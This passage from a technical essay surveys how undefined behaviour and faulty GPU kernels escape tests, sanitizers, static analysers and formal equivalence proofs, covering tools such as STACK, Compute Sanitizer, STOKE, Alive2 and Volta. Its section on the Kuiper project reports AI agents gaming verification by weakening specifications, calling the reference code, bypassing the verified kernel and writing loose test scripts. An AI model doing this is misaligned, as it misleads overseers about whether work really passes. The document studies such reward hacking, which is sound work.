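For the line `return 0` in `has_room`, R(x) is the condition `x + 1 < x`. If integers wrap round, this is true only for x = 2,147,483,647. U(x) is also true for that value, so no x satisfies "R(x) and not U(x)", and STACK reports the line. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, checks this without running the code, so the result doesn't depend on whether any test would have tried the largest integer.

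STACK found 160 previously unknown bugs in widely used systems, including the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, and the developers confirmed and fixed them. A later article, *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2016), reports that the consequences of such bugs range from incorrect behaviour to missing security checks. Compilers differ in which checks they delete, so code that works with one can fail with another. STACK does not replace the sanitizers, because it reports undefined behaviour only where a compiler could use it to remove or simplify code.

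### Faults in the sanitizers themselves

A sanitizer can also miss an error it is supposed to catch. *UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) tests sanitizers by generating C programs that contain a known undefined operation and checking whether the sanitizer reports it. A missing report does not always mean that the sanitizer is faulty, because the compiler may have legitimately removed the operation first. UBfuzz therefore compares two builds of the same program, one that produces a report and one that does not. If the build without a report still executes the undefined operation, the sanitizer has missed it. Li and Su found such faults in the sanitizers of both GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang.

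### Checking GPU kernels

For GPU kernels, Nvidia supplies a separate set of tools. Its manual, Nvidia's *Compute Sanitizer*, describes four, of which the user runs one at a time:

| Tool | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| memcheck (the default) | Accesses outside allocated memory or at badly aligned addresses | Overruns into a neighbouring allocation, unless the user adds padding or recompiles the program |
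| racecheck | Threads that access the same shared memory in no fixed order | Races in the GPU's main memory |
| initcheck | Reads of memory that the program never filled | Shared memory, unless the user selects it |
| synccheck | Incorrect use of barriers, where threads wait for each other | Some cases in which a thread never reaches a barrier where others expect it |

Racecheck can detect the timing assumption that Biberstein and colleagues found in 80 AI-generated kernels, at least where the threads exchange data through shared memory. In one example from its manual, one thread writes a number and another thread in the same warp reads it with no barrier between them. Racecheck warns about this even if the chip happens to run the threads in step and the answer is right. Nvidia says developers must fix such warnings when they move code from chips older than its 2017 generation.

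Memcheck's main gap, which resembles AddressSanitizer's, is that it can miss an overrun that lands in other memory belonging to the program. Nvidia's *Better Bug Detection* demonstrates this with a kernel that should multiply 512 numbers by 3 but, because of a `<=` in place of a `<`, also changes whatever follows them. The program ran normally and gave the right result, but memcheck reported the overrun. The engineers then created a second array, which happened to lie directly after the first, and memcheck reported no errors. Nvidia adds that GCC's and Clang's AddressSanitizer have the same shortcoming. This is true of long overruns, but their guard zones would normally catch an overrun of one element.

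Memcheck can leave gaps between allocations to catch such errors, but this uses extra memory and cannot be done for shared memory. CUDA 13.1 introduced a better method, in which the compiler attaches the start and end of the array to each pointer. Memcheck can then detect an access outside the intended array, and it caught the overrun in the example. In some cases, the overhead is also nearly ten times lower with this method.

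The new checks use extra registers, the small stores that hold each thread's current values. A kernel that already uses most of the available registers may therefore fail to start, and this is especially likely for heavily optimised kernels. The added instructions also change the order in which threads run, so a kernel with a race may behave differently during the check.

PyTorch's memory management can also hide errors from memcheck and initcheck in tests like KernelBench's. PyTorch requests GPU memory in large blocks and divides them among tensors itself. Memcheck can treat such a block as one allocation and miss an overrun from one tensor into the next. PyTorch also reuses memory within a block without returning it to Nvidia's software, so initcheck can accept a leftover reference answer as initialised data. Anyone who runs these tools on a PyTorch program should therefore turn off this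 pooling first.

Compute Sanitizer has also had bugs. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for versions from 2024 to 2026 list fixes for missed errors in memcheck, racecheck and synccheck, and many more fixes for false alarms.

### Reads past the end of an array that returned zeros

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a case very close to the faulty `total` function. The researchers were verifying a convolution kernel that a language model had written and improved over 13 rounds, until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Their tool, Volta (not the Nvidia chip generation), proves that a kernel matches a reference solution and checks each memory access. During this work they found that a kernel can read past the end of a shared-memory array without crashing, and that Compute Sanitizer may not report it.

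Their example uses 64 threads and an array of 48 numbers. In simplified form, where `tid` is the thread's number from 0 to 63:

```c
__shared__ int table[48];
int v = table[tid];
if (tid < 48)
    use(v);
```

Threads 48 to 63 read beyond the end of the array. The `if` stops them from using the value, but comes too late to stop them from reading it. Driscoll and colleagues ran the code on GPUs from three Nvidia generations (Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell). It caused no errors, and the stray reads returned zeros. Volta rejected it. The repaired version checks the thread number first:

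```c
__shared__ int table[48];
if (tid < 48) {
    int v = table[tid];
    use(v);
}
```

Both versions give the same output on current chips. The original is a mild platform exploit because it relies only on the stray reads being harmless. A kernel that added up all 64 values would also rely on those reads returning zeros, as `total` does, and its sum would still be correct on the chips in this experiment. Nvidia guarantees neither behaviour, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that future hardware may not tolerate such reads.

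Two discussions on Nvidia's developer forum suggest why Compute Sanitizer can miss out-of-bounds reads of shared memory. In *Shared memory bounds check off by 1(024)*, a user with an Ampere-generation chip declared an array `a` with a single four-byte integer. The tool reported a read of `a[257]` but not reads of `a[1]` or `a[256]`. Since the Ampere generation, the system has reserved 1,024 bytes of shared memory for its own use, and `a[257]` is the first element beyond those bytes and the array's own four. A reply explains that the tool cannot distinguish reserved from ordinary shared memory on Ampere and the related Ada chips, but can from Hopper onwards. In the 48-number example, the stray reads extend only 64 bytes past the end of the array.

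The other discussion, *Shared memory access violation does not (always) trigger compute-sanitizer*, describes a kernel whose 32 threads stored numbers in shared memory that the program had never requested, then read them back to produce its output. On three Ampere and Ada chips (the A10, A100 and L4), the output was correct and Compute Sanitizer reported nothing. On a Blackwell chip, the RTX 5080, Compute Sanitizer reported an error. A person wrote this kernel, but an automated search on an A100 could have kept it even after running memcheck on every candidate.

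The reserved memory explains why Compute Sanitizer can miss reads on Ampere. Driscoll and colleagues do not say on which of their three chip generations it missed the reads, so there may be another gap on the newer chips. Version 2026.3 added the ability to detect accesses outside a program's shared memory, but according to Nvidia this works only on Hopper and newer chips, and only if the user recompiles the program with the new checks. Developers of A100 kernels would do well to check them on a newer chip too.

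### What static analysers find in AI-generated code

A static analyser can examine branches that no test executes. But it usually cannot determine the exact values of variables, so it must either report faults that cannot occur or miss some that can. For example, FaialAA, a static race checker for GPU programs, reports a false race when each thread stores its own number at its own position in an array, reads the number back, and uses it as the position for a second write. The threads all write to different positions, but FaialAA does not track the stored number. It did detect real races in early versions of five kernels from OpenMM, a library for molecular simulation, and Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training language models.

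Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, used the Clang Static Analyzer to compare C code by GPT-4o with human code for the same tasks. The analyzer found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's code on 202 programming-contest problems and 7.1% more on common algorithms and data structures. For example, GPT-4o's version of a function that creates a graph did not check that the requested size was non-negative or that memory allocation had succeeded, while the human version checked both.

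The human code came from popular public collections, so it may be better than average. Also, a missing check for a negative size is a fault only if the function has to accept such sizes. But GPT-4o did make clear mistakes. Chong and colleagues removed one letter from an alphabet in a program and asked GPT-4o to fill in the size of a buffer based on that alphabet. It was right in only 41.6% of 1,000 attempts. It often answered as if the alphabet were complete, which made the program write one byte past the end of the buffer.

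When the researchers gave GPT-4o the analyser's findings and asked for corrections, it fixed some faults but sometimes introduced new ones, even in files that had none before. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

A more recent study reports that static analysers miss almost everything. In April 2026, Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, presented COBALT, a tool that combines pattern matching with a solver. It flagged 55.8% of 3,500 programs that seven models had written for security-related tasks. To compare it with six established analysers, they used an earlier set of 250 programs from five models, 87 of them in C and 163 in Python:

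| Tool | Programs examined | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COBALT | 250 | 162 |
| Semgrep | 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 (Python) | 5 |
| FlawFinder | 87 (C) | 4 |
| Cppcheck | 87 (C) | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 (C) | 0 |
| CodeQL | 90 that COBALT's solver had confirmed | 0 |

Blain and Noiseux describe the 90 confirmed findings as formally proven vulnerabilities and report that the other tools together missed 88 of them. They founded the company behind COBALT and judged the other tools against COBALT's own findings. The comparison could therefore penalise a tool for not repeating COBALT's false alarms. The paper also attributes a combined detection rate of 7.6% to all six tools, but this is the rate for Semgrep and Bandit alone.

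The word "proven" is misleading too. COBALT looks for patterns such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests memory for n integers, where no check limits n. The solver then looks for a 32-bit number n that satisfies

4n < n

in arithmetic that wraps round at 2³². One solution is n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which 4n wraps round to 4. A program that requested memory for about a billion integers would then receive four bytes. But the formula has this solution whatever the rest of the program does. On a 64-bit machine, C normally calculates the size with 64 bits, so the multiplication does not wrap round, and the request either succeeds or fails. The solver has confirmed a fact about 32-bit arithmetic, which does not show that anyone can trigger an overflow in the program. Of the 90 confirmed findings, 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers do not overflow, so this formula does not apply to them.

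Running the programs provided only limited support. Blain and Noiseux selected seven findings and report that six caused crashes under AddressSanitizer. Two of the six were a weak password hash and a database injection, which are real security faults but not memory errors. Another was a request for too much memory. The other three were accesses outside an array, the kind of error AddressSanitizer is designed to confirm. However, three selected cases are not enough to estimate a rate for the whole set.

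Blain and Noiseux conclude that ordinary static analysers are inherently unable to detect an overflow in a requested memory size. Chong and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because the issues they list in GPT-4o's code include "malloc overflow", the Clang analyser's term for such a fault. The two studies may have enabled different optional checks. Analyser developers have a reason to leave such a check off by default, because it would flag a very common line of C that is harmless in most programs.

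## Can a formal proof rule it out?

Tests and sanitizers check only the runs that somebody tries. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, about every run that the specification permits. For optimised code, the usual method is equivalence checking, which proves that a new program gives the same output as a reference solution on every valid input. The proof is just as strong if a search tried a million candidates before finding that program. In the earlier formula for the share of exploits among passing programs, q / (p + q), q is zero for every kind of exploit that the proof covers.

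### Tests as a filter and proof as a gate

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same thing as a given one. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes one that tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found a match. The first version checked each candidate by converting it into a formula of boolean logic. It checked about 40 programs per second, which limited the search to programs of three instructions. Massalin then ran the candidates on a few chosen inputs instead, which raised the speed to 50,000 per second and made programs of about a dozen instructions practical.

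One task was the signum function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The first three test inputs were −1,000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input. Programs that passed also had to be right on every integer from −1,024 to 1,024. The search found a four-instruction program, while the compiler had used nine instructions. This program doubles the number only to move its sign into the carry flag, a single bit that the processor uses in long additions. The program is within its specification because the processor's manual documents the carry flag, although the method looks like an exploit.

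Massalin meant to run the boolean check on every program that passed the tests, but the formulas for most interesting programs were too large for memory. Massalin inspected the results by hand instead and had "yet to find an incorrect program". The signum tests covered only 2,049 of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. They probably sufficed because a program of four instructions has little room for special cases, but AI-written programs are usually much longer.

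Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, restored the proof. Their system, STOKE, changes programs of up to 50 instructions at random and works as follows:

1. STOKE runs the original program on 32 inputs, normally random ones, and records the outputs.
2. It makes a random change to a candidate, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two.
3. It runs the candidate on the same inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. It adds penalties for crashes and for reading memory or registers with undefined contents. When it is optimising for speed, the cost also includes an estimate of the running time.
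4. It keeps the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−0.1d), so that the search can escape from dead ends.
5. When a candidate passes every test, STOKE converts both programs into formulas. It asks a solver for a starting state of the registers and memory from which their outputs would differ.
6. If there is no such state, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests and the search continues.

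The tests come first because they are fast. Per second, STOKE could run just under 500,000 tests but well under 100 proofs. The search can also use the number of wrong bits to measure how close a candidate is to being correct, while a proof only succeeds or fails.

The last step prevents overfitting to the tests. Suppose a candidate is wrong only for the largest 32-bit integer, as the `has_room` function can be. The 32 random inputs would almost certainly miss that number, but the solver can find it by analysing the formulas. Every later candidate with the same fault then fails a quick test. Schkufza and colleagues report needing few such counterexamples in practice.

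STOKE's best-known result is its version of a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. This version had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's fully optimised code. It used one wide multiplication instruction where GCC's code used four narrower ones, and the solver proved STOKE's version equivalent to the original.

The search was less successful at rounding a number up to the next power of two. The answer contains a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong per test. That program therefore scores as nearly correct, although it is no closer to a real solution. STOKE could not build a correct program from scratch for this task or for two others with similar near misses. The zero program never passed, because STOKE requires every bit to be right.

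STOKE handles only code without loops. To keep the proofs fast, it also treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown operations that give equal results for equal inputs. It may therefore fail to prove that multiplying a number by 8 is the same as shifting it left by three bits. This simplification can make it reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one.

### What equivalence means when behaviour is undefined

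"The same output on every input" is the wrong requirement if the original program has undefined behaviour, because it then has no particular output to match. Alive2, a tool that Nuno Lopes, John Regehr and colleagues presented in 2021, uses a rule called *refinement* to check the changes made by LLVM's optimiser. Let S(x) be the set of results that the original program permits on input x, and let T(x) be the set that the changed program permits. The change is valid if

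T(x) ⊆ S(x) for every x

The new program may do only what the old one was allowed to do. If the old program performs an undefined operation on x, S(x) contains every possible result, so any replacement is acceptable for that input.

In `has_room`, for example, the check overflows for the largest integer, so S(x) contains everything and Alive2 would accept the compiler's replacement, `return 1`. Suppose instead that the original uses the correct check, `x == INT_MAX`, and somebody replaces it with `x + 1 < x`. For the largest integer, S(x) contains only the result 0, but T(x) contains everything. Alive2 would reject the change, even if the replacement gave the right answer on every existing machine.

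A refinement check can thus expose a platform exploit without needing a machine on which the exploit fails. The faulty `total` function also breaks the rule, because its extra read is undefined when the array has exactly five elements. The rule covers unspecified behaviour too. If the standard permits 4 or −4, a compiler may choose one of them, but it may not replace a program that always returns 4 with one that can return either.

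Alive2 uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the rule. It follows loops only for a limited number of steps, so it can miss a fault that appears later. Its developers reported 47 new bugs in LLVM. Their work also led to corrections in the description of LLVM's language, which had been unclear in places about undefined behaviour.

### How Volta compares two GPU kernels

GPU kernels are harder to compare because thousands of threads can take their steps in almost any order. Driscoll and colleagues say their tool, Volta, generalises the method of Alive, Alive2's predecessor, to many threads. It reads kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia documents for its GPUs, so it doesn't depend on how the kernels were written. Volta executes each kernel *symbolically*, using symbols such as x₀ in place of the input numbers, so each operation extends a formula.

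The paper's introductory example is a softmax over four numbers, with one thread per number. In the reference kernel, thread i calculates e^xᵢ and stores it in a shared array. It then waits at a barrier until all four threads have arrived, adds up the array, and divides its own entry by the total.

Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then thread 1, and so on. It records which memory locations each thread reads and writes, and clears the record after the barrier because the barrier ensures that earlier accesses happen before later ones. If the barrier were missing, thread 0 would read an entry that thread 1 writes, in no guaranteed order, and Volta would report a race. Volta reports a deadlock if every remaining thread is waiting and no barrier can open.

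Neither happens in the correct reference kernel. Its first output is

y₀ = e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)

Volta has examined only one order of execution. In this example, each thread takes six steps after the barrier, and the steps of four threads can interleave in about 2.3 trillion ways. Driscoll and colleagues proved that one order is enough. If it finishes without a race, every order gives the same result, and if it deadlocks, every order does. Without races, neighbouring steps by different threads either touch different locations or only read, so swapping them changes nothing. Repeated swaps can turn any order into any other. The researchers checked the central part of the proof with Agda, a program for verifying proofs.

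The second kernel uses the method of FlashAttention, a fast algorithm for language models. It goes through the row once, keeping the largest number so far and a running total that it rescales whenever it meets a larger number. Let M₁ be the larger of x₀ and x₁, M₂ the largest of the first three numbers, and M₃ the largest of all four. The first output is then

y₀ = e^(x₀−M₃) / D

where

D = ((e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁)) · e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂)) · e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃)

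This looks quite different from the reference's formula, but multiplying out the brackets shows that they are equal. The exponents in the first term add up to x₀ − M₁ + M₁ − M₂ + M₂ − M₃, which is x₀ − M₃. The other terms simplify in the same way, so

D = e^(−M₃) · (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)

The factor e^(−M₃) also appears in the numerator and cancels.

Volta does this automatically. It brings both formulas into a standard form, subtracts one from the other and collects terms with the same exponent. This relies on a theorem about sums of the form

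p₁ · e^h₁ + p₂ · e^h₂ + … + pₘ · e^hₘ

where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs, and the h's are all different and have no constant term. Driscoll and colleagues proved that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. With a single input x, the idea is to divide by the exponential that grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to nothing, so the polynomial that remains must be zero. The same argument then applies to the rest. Comparing coefficients therefore settles the question for every input at once. The theorem does not cover maxima or exponentials inside exponentials, which Volta simplifies with separate rules.

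The general-purpose solver Z3 could not decide the equivalent question for three FlashAttention kernels, even when the researchers supplied the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y).

### What Volta accepted and rejected

Volta took about 46 seconds to prove that the AI-written convolution kernel from the previous section matched its reference. Driscoll and colleagues also had Claude Code write three faster versions of a matrix multiplication, one of which used the GPU's special matrix hardware. Volta proved each equivalent to the original in less than a minute.

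Volta rejected three human-written kernels from *Optimizing Parallel Reduction in CUDA*, a widely cited Nvidia tutorial by Mark Harris that presents seven increasingly fast ways to add up an array. It proved the first four versions equivalent and found races in the last three, taking about a millisecond for each. Those three assume that the threads of a warp move in step. When Nvidia stopped guaranteeing this, the unchanged kernels became platform exploits.

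### What an equivalence proof leaves out

Volta treats the numbers in a kernel as real numbers, with no rounding. Driscoll and colleagues chose this because optimised kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit, so an exact comparison would reject nearly all of them. But as a result, Volta can prove a numerically poor kernel equivalent to its reference. The kernel that lost precision by subtracting two nearly equal numbers was algebraically correct, so the proof would not rule it out.

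Volta also treats a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers as having no effect, so a kernel that computes in lower precision than the task requires could pass its proof. Computing in lower precision was the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, and developers still need numerical tests to catch it. The proof does catch wrong formulas whose errors are too small for those tests to detect.

Each proof covers fixed array sizes and a fixed number of threads, so it doesn't show how the kernel behaves at other sizes. Branches and memory addresses also must not depend on the data, which excludes sorting and kernels that select the largest entries of a list, such as the token-selection kernel by Luo and colleagues. Volta rejects kernels that break these conditions.

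Driscoll and colleagues left a less obvious gap by checking only the first block of threads in each kernel. In their example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each block computes a 64 × 64 piece of the result, so the proof covers one block out of 4,096. They assume the other blocks behave the same way. This is reasonable for ordinary kernels, but a search that kept whatever Volta accepted could find a kernel that computes the first piece and skips the rest. An ordinary test would catch that immediately. Volta could also check every block separately, but that would take much more computation.

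No tool can decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case. Suppose one program returns 0 immediately, and another runs an arbitrary program Q and then returns 0. The two are equivalent if and only if Q eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. Verification tools therefore restrict the programs they accept, search only up to a limit, or require a proof from the programmer.

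### Asking AI to write the proof as well

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, took the last of these approaches. They argue that tests are inadequate for AI-written kernels, citing three that KernelBench accepted for its softmax task: one with a missing barrier, one that skipped half of its output, and one that stored every result one place too far to the right. They add that no practical test would find a kernel that fails only on a few secret input values. A proof covering all inputs would find such a kernel.

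AI agents have written kernels in Kuiper, a language in which a program includes its own specification. The specification lists what must be true before each function runs and what is guaranteed to be true afterwards. For a matrix multiplication, for example, the output must equal the mathematical product of the two inputs. Kuiper's verifier checks the program against its specification, and another tool translates the program into CUDA. One proof can cover many sizes and memory layouts, whereas Volta needs a new proof for each size.

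The agents first wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's tests. At this stage they could skip proofs with `admit()`, a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. After the tests passed, they wrote the full specification and proof. When a proof failed, the verifier identified the unproved claim and the agent tried again. As in STOKE, quick tests removed most mistakes before the more demanding proof step.

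The project produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code, while a person planned the work and reviewed the results. ProofWright, a different system, adds proofs to CUDA kernels after an AI has written them. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it proved that the kernels for 74% of the same tasks were free of memory errors and races, but proved only 14% equivalent to the reference.

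The Kuiper results come with qualifications. A few proofs about which parts of the GPU can access which memory are still missing, and the agents' kernels are generally slower than hand-tuned ones. Short pieces of unverified code also connect the kernels to the benchmark. The most important qualification is that only some of the specifications require exactly the right floating-point result (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its appendix). The rest require only that the output approximate the correct real number, with no limit on the error.

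A kernel can satisfy a formal specification and still fail a numerical test. In one matrix-vector task, a simple kernel that added its products from left to right differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5 and failed KernelBench's test. A more careful method of summation reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both kernels satisfy the same formal specification, which would permit even larger errors than 53.5. Each correct value is a sum of about a million products. If the inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, as in other KernelBench tasks, the values were around 262,000, not of order one as the paper describes them, and the larger error was only about 0.02%.

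### Proving the wrong thing

A valid proof can still be useless if the specification is too weak. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a verifier would rightly accept the GenProg program that returned an empty list. An impossible condition on the inputs can cause a similar problem. If a function has to return a correct result only for lists whose length is both even and odd, any code meets the specification, because no such list exists.

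An AI system that writes both the program and its specification can therefore pass by making the specification easier to meet. Martínez and Sorensen say that their agents did not often do this when the instructions made clear that verification was required, but they give no count. The agents more often avoided verification altogether. Early in the project, they repeatedly submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference, or CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel. Some wrote their own test scripts with tolerances loose enough to pass. The researchers had to forbid each of these in writing and require every solution to use KernelBench's own checker.

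They also searched the finished code for `admit()` and similar commands, and sometimes had another agent look for suspicious solutions. A person still reviewed each one. Martínez and Sorensen argue that this review is manageable because a specification is much shorter than the code and can serve many kernels. The argument is convincing for matrix multiplication, which has a standard mathematical definition, but weaker for most other software. To specify what a web framework should do, someone would first have to settle many details that its developers have never written down.

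### Bugs in verified software

The C compiler CompCert suggests that formal proof can prevent many errors but not all. Its developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs free of undefined behaviour. They found more than 325 bugs, and every other compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert, they found errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but none of the optimiser errors found in the other compilers. After its developers fixed the reported errors, further testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

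One CompCert error came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the rule that a certain number in an instruction had to fit into 16 bits. The proof was correct for that model, but the compiler could still produce an instruction that the real processor did not have. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system or network, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools. One tool could report success after its solver had crashed, much as GenProg's harness recorded some crashes as passes. The researchers found no errors in the communication protocols that the developers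 had proved correct.

These findings suggest that testing of a verified program should focus on its interfaces and assumptions, which make up a small part of the whole. But an AI system that searches for anything the verifier accepts could also exploit faults in the verifier. Kuiper's results depend on its verifier, its solver, the translation to CUDA and Nvidia's compiler. A fault in any of them could invalidate a proof, though a single repair would benefit every kernel.

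The machine model also determines which platform exploits a proof can exclude. Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects that no digital description of the chip contains, so nobody could use such a description to prove the circuit correct. That is the desired outcome for code that must work on every chip of the same type. But a program proved correct in the model can still fail on a real chip that overheats or has a design fault, because the model omits those problems too.

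A model that includes guarantees missing from the specification is more dangerous, because a verifier can then prove code correct even if it exploits them. Volta treats reads past the end of a shared array as errors, although these reads returned zeros on every chip that Driscoll and colleagues tried. If the researchers had added that observation to the model as a rule, Volta could have proved a kernel correct even if it depended on the zeros.
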